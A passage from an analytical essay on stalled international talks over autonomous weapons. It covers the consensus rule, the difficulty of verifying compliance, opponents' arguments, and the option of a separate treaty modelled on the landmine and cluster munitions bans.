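This is only an illustration, because real governments watch one another and may suffer politically for objecting alone. It does show why a text that nearly every state supports can still fail, and why delegates keep weakening it. Consensus also has the advantage of giving the states with the most advanced weapons a reason to keep negotiating. South Korea and Japan both stressed the need to include those states.

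The rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. That was a narrow ban on a cruel weapon that few armed forces thought they needed. Autonomy is much more useful to them, particularly when an enemy jams their radios.

The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies a second cause. Two rival states might both prefer that neither use weapons that hunt people, but each may still refuse a ban because the worst outcome for either is to comply while the other cheats. Creutz similarly attributes the great powers' reluctance to their rivalry and their wish to preserve a military advantage.

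This fear is harder to remove because compliance is difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles or measure a warhead, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that does not. An army could show an inspector the kind that waits, then load different software afterwards. Records of each attack would help, but armies have reason to keep them from an enemy.

This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would stop a determined cheat, but a weaker reason to have no treaty. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and compliance with existing rules on proportionality is at least as hard to verify. States may also comply because their own lawyers, soldiers and arms companies take the rule seriously. This effect would be strongest in countries with courts and a free press, so a government that expects to fight a country without them worries that the treaty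 would restrain its own forces more than the enemy's.

### What the opponents fear

Opponents of new rules have substantive arguments. Russia and the United States think autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm, so a broad ban might forbid a weapon that distinguishes civilians from military targets better than the one it replaces. The technology is also changing quickly, so a definition based on today's software may in ten years cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The United States has asked for specialised subgroups to work on legal and technical details, and for voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. Both would be useful whatever kind of legal instrument follows.

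None of this explains why Russia objected to negotiating. A state that joins negotiations does not have to sign the result, and under the consensus rule Russia could still have rejected any final text. Its diplomats may have feared that a mandate to negotiate would create an expectation that would be embarrassing not to meet. Løvold reports that they also said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

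Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that treating everything short of a ban as a failure can hide points on which states agree. The September report partly supports this view, since even Russia accepted text on human judgement and control. But voluntary agreements have also lost support, including among some states that find a treaty too rigid. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. SIPRI notes that the next summit moved from September 2025 to February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed the new text there, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

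### A treaty made elsewhere

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention. States have done this twice. After the Convention's parties agreed to only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, which they signed in December 1997. When the Convention failed to produce a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, Norway started separate talks in February 2007, and the participating states adopted a treaty 15 months later.

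The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The treaties still led many members to destroy their stocks and made some companies and banks unwilling to deal in the weapons. But this restraint has weakened where governments feel threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025, Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the landmine treaty.

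A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would face greater difficulties. Members can destroy landmines in front of witnesses, but autonomy is often a setting in software they also use for navigation. States that rely on drones for their defence would also have to give up more. Even so, the treaty could set a clear standard for its members, give their arms companies a reason to build in human control, and settle some definitions before other states joined.

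South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September that separate negotiations could fragment the rules. This would be a real problem if two treaties defined the same weapon differently. But the states in favour of separate negotiations could reduce the risk by starting from the elements that everyone accepted in September and adding the prohibitions that were left out for lack of consensus.

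Panama also raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Seventy parties would be enough. Adopting the protocol at the conference would require consensus, so any party could still block it.

States could also take part in the two-year process in Geneva while preparing a separate treaty. If talks on that treaty began in early 2027 and took as long as those on cluster munitions, states would have a text by the middle of 2028, a few months before the Geneva mandate ends. Russia and the United States would then have to decide whether to block an instrument in Geneva when other states already had their own.
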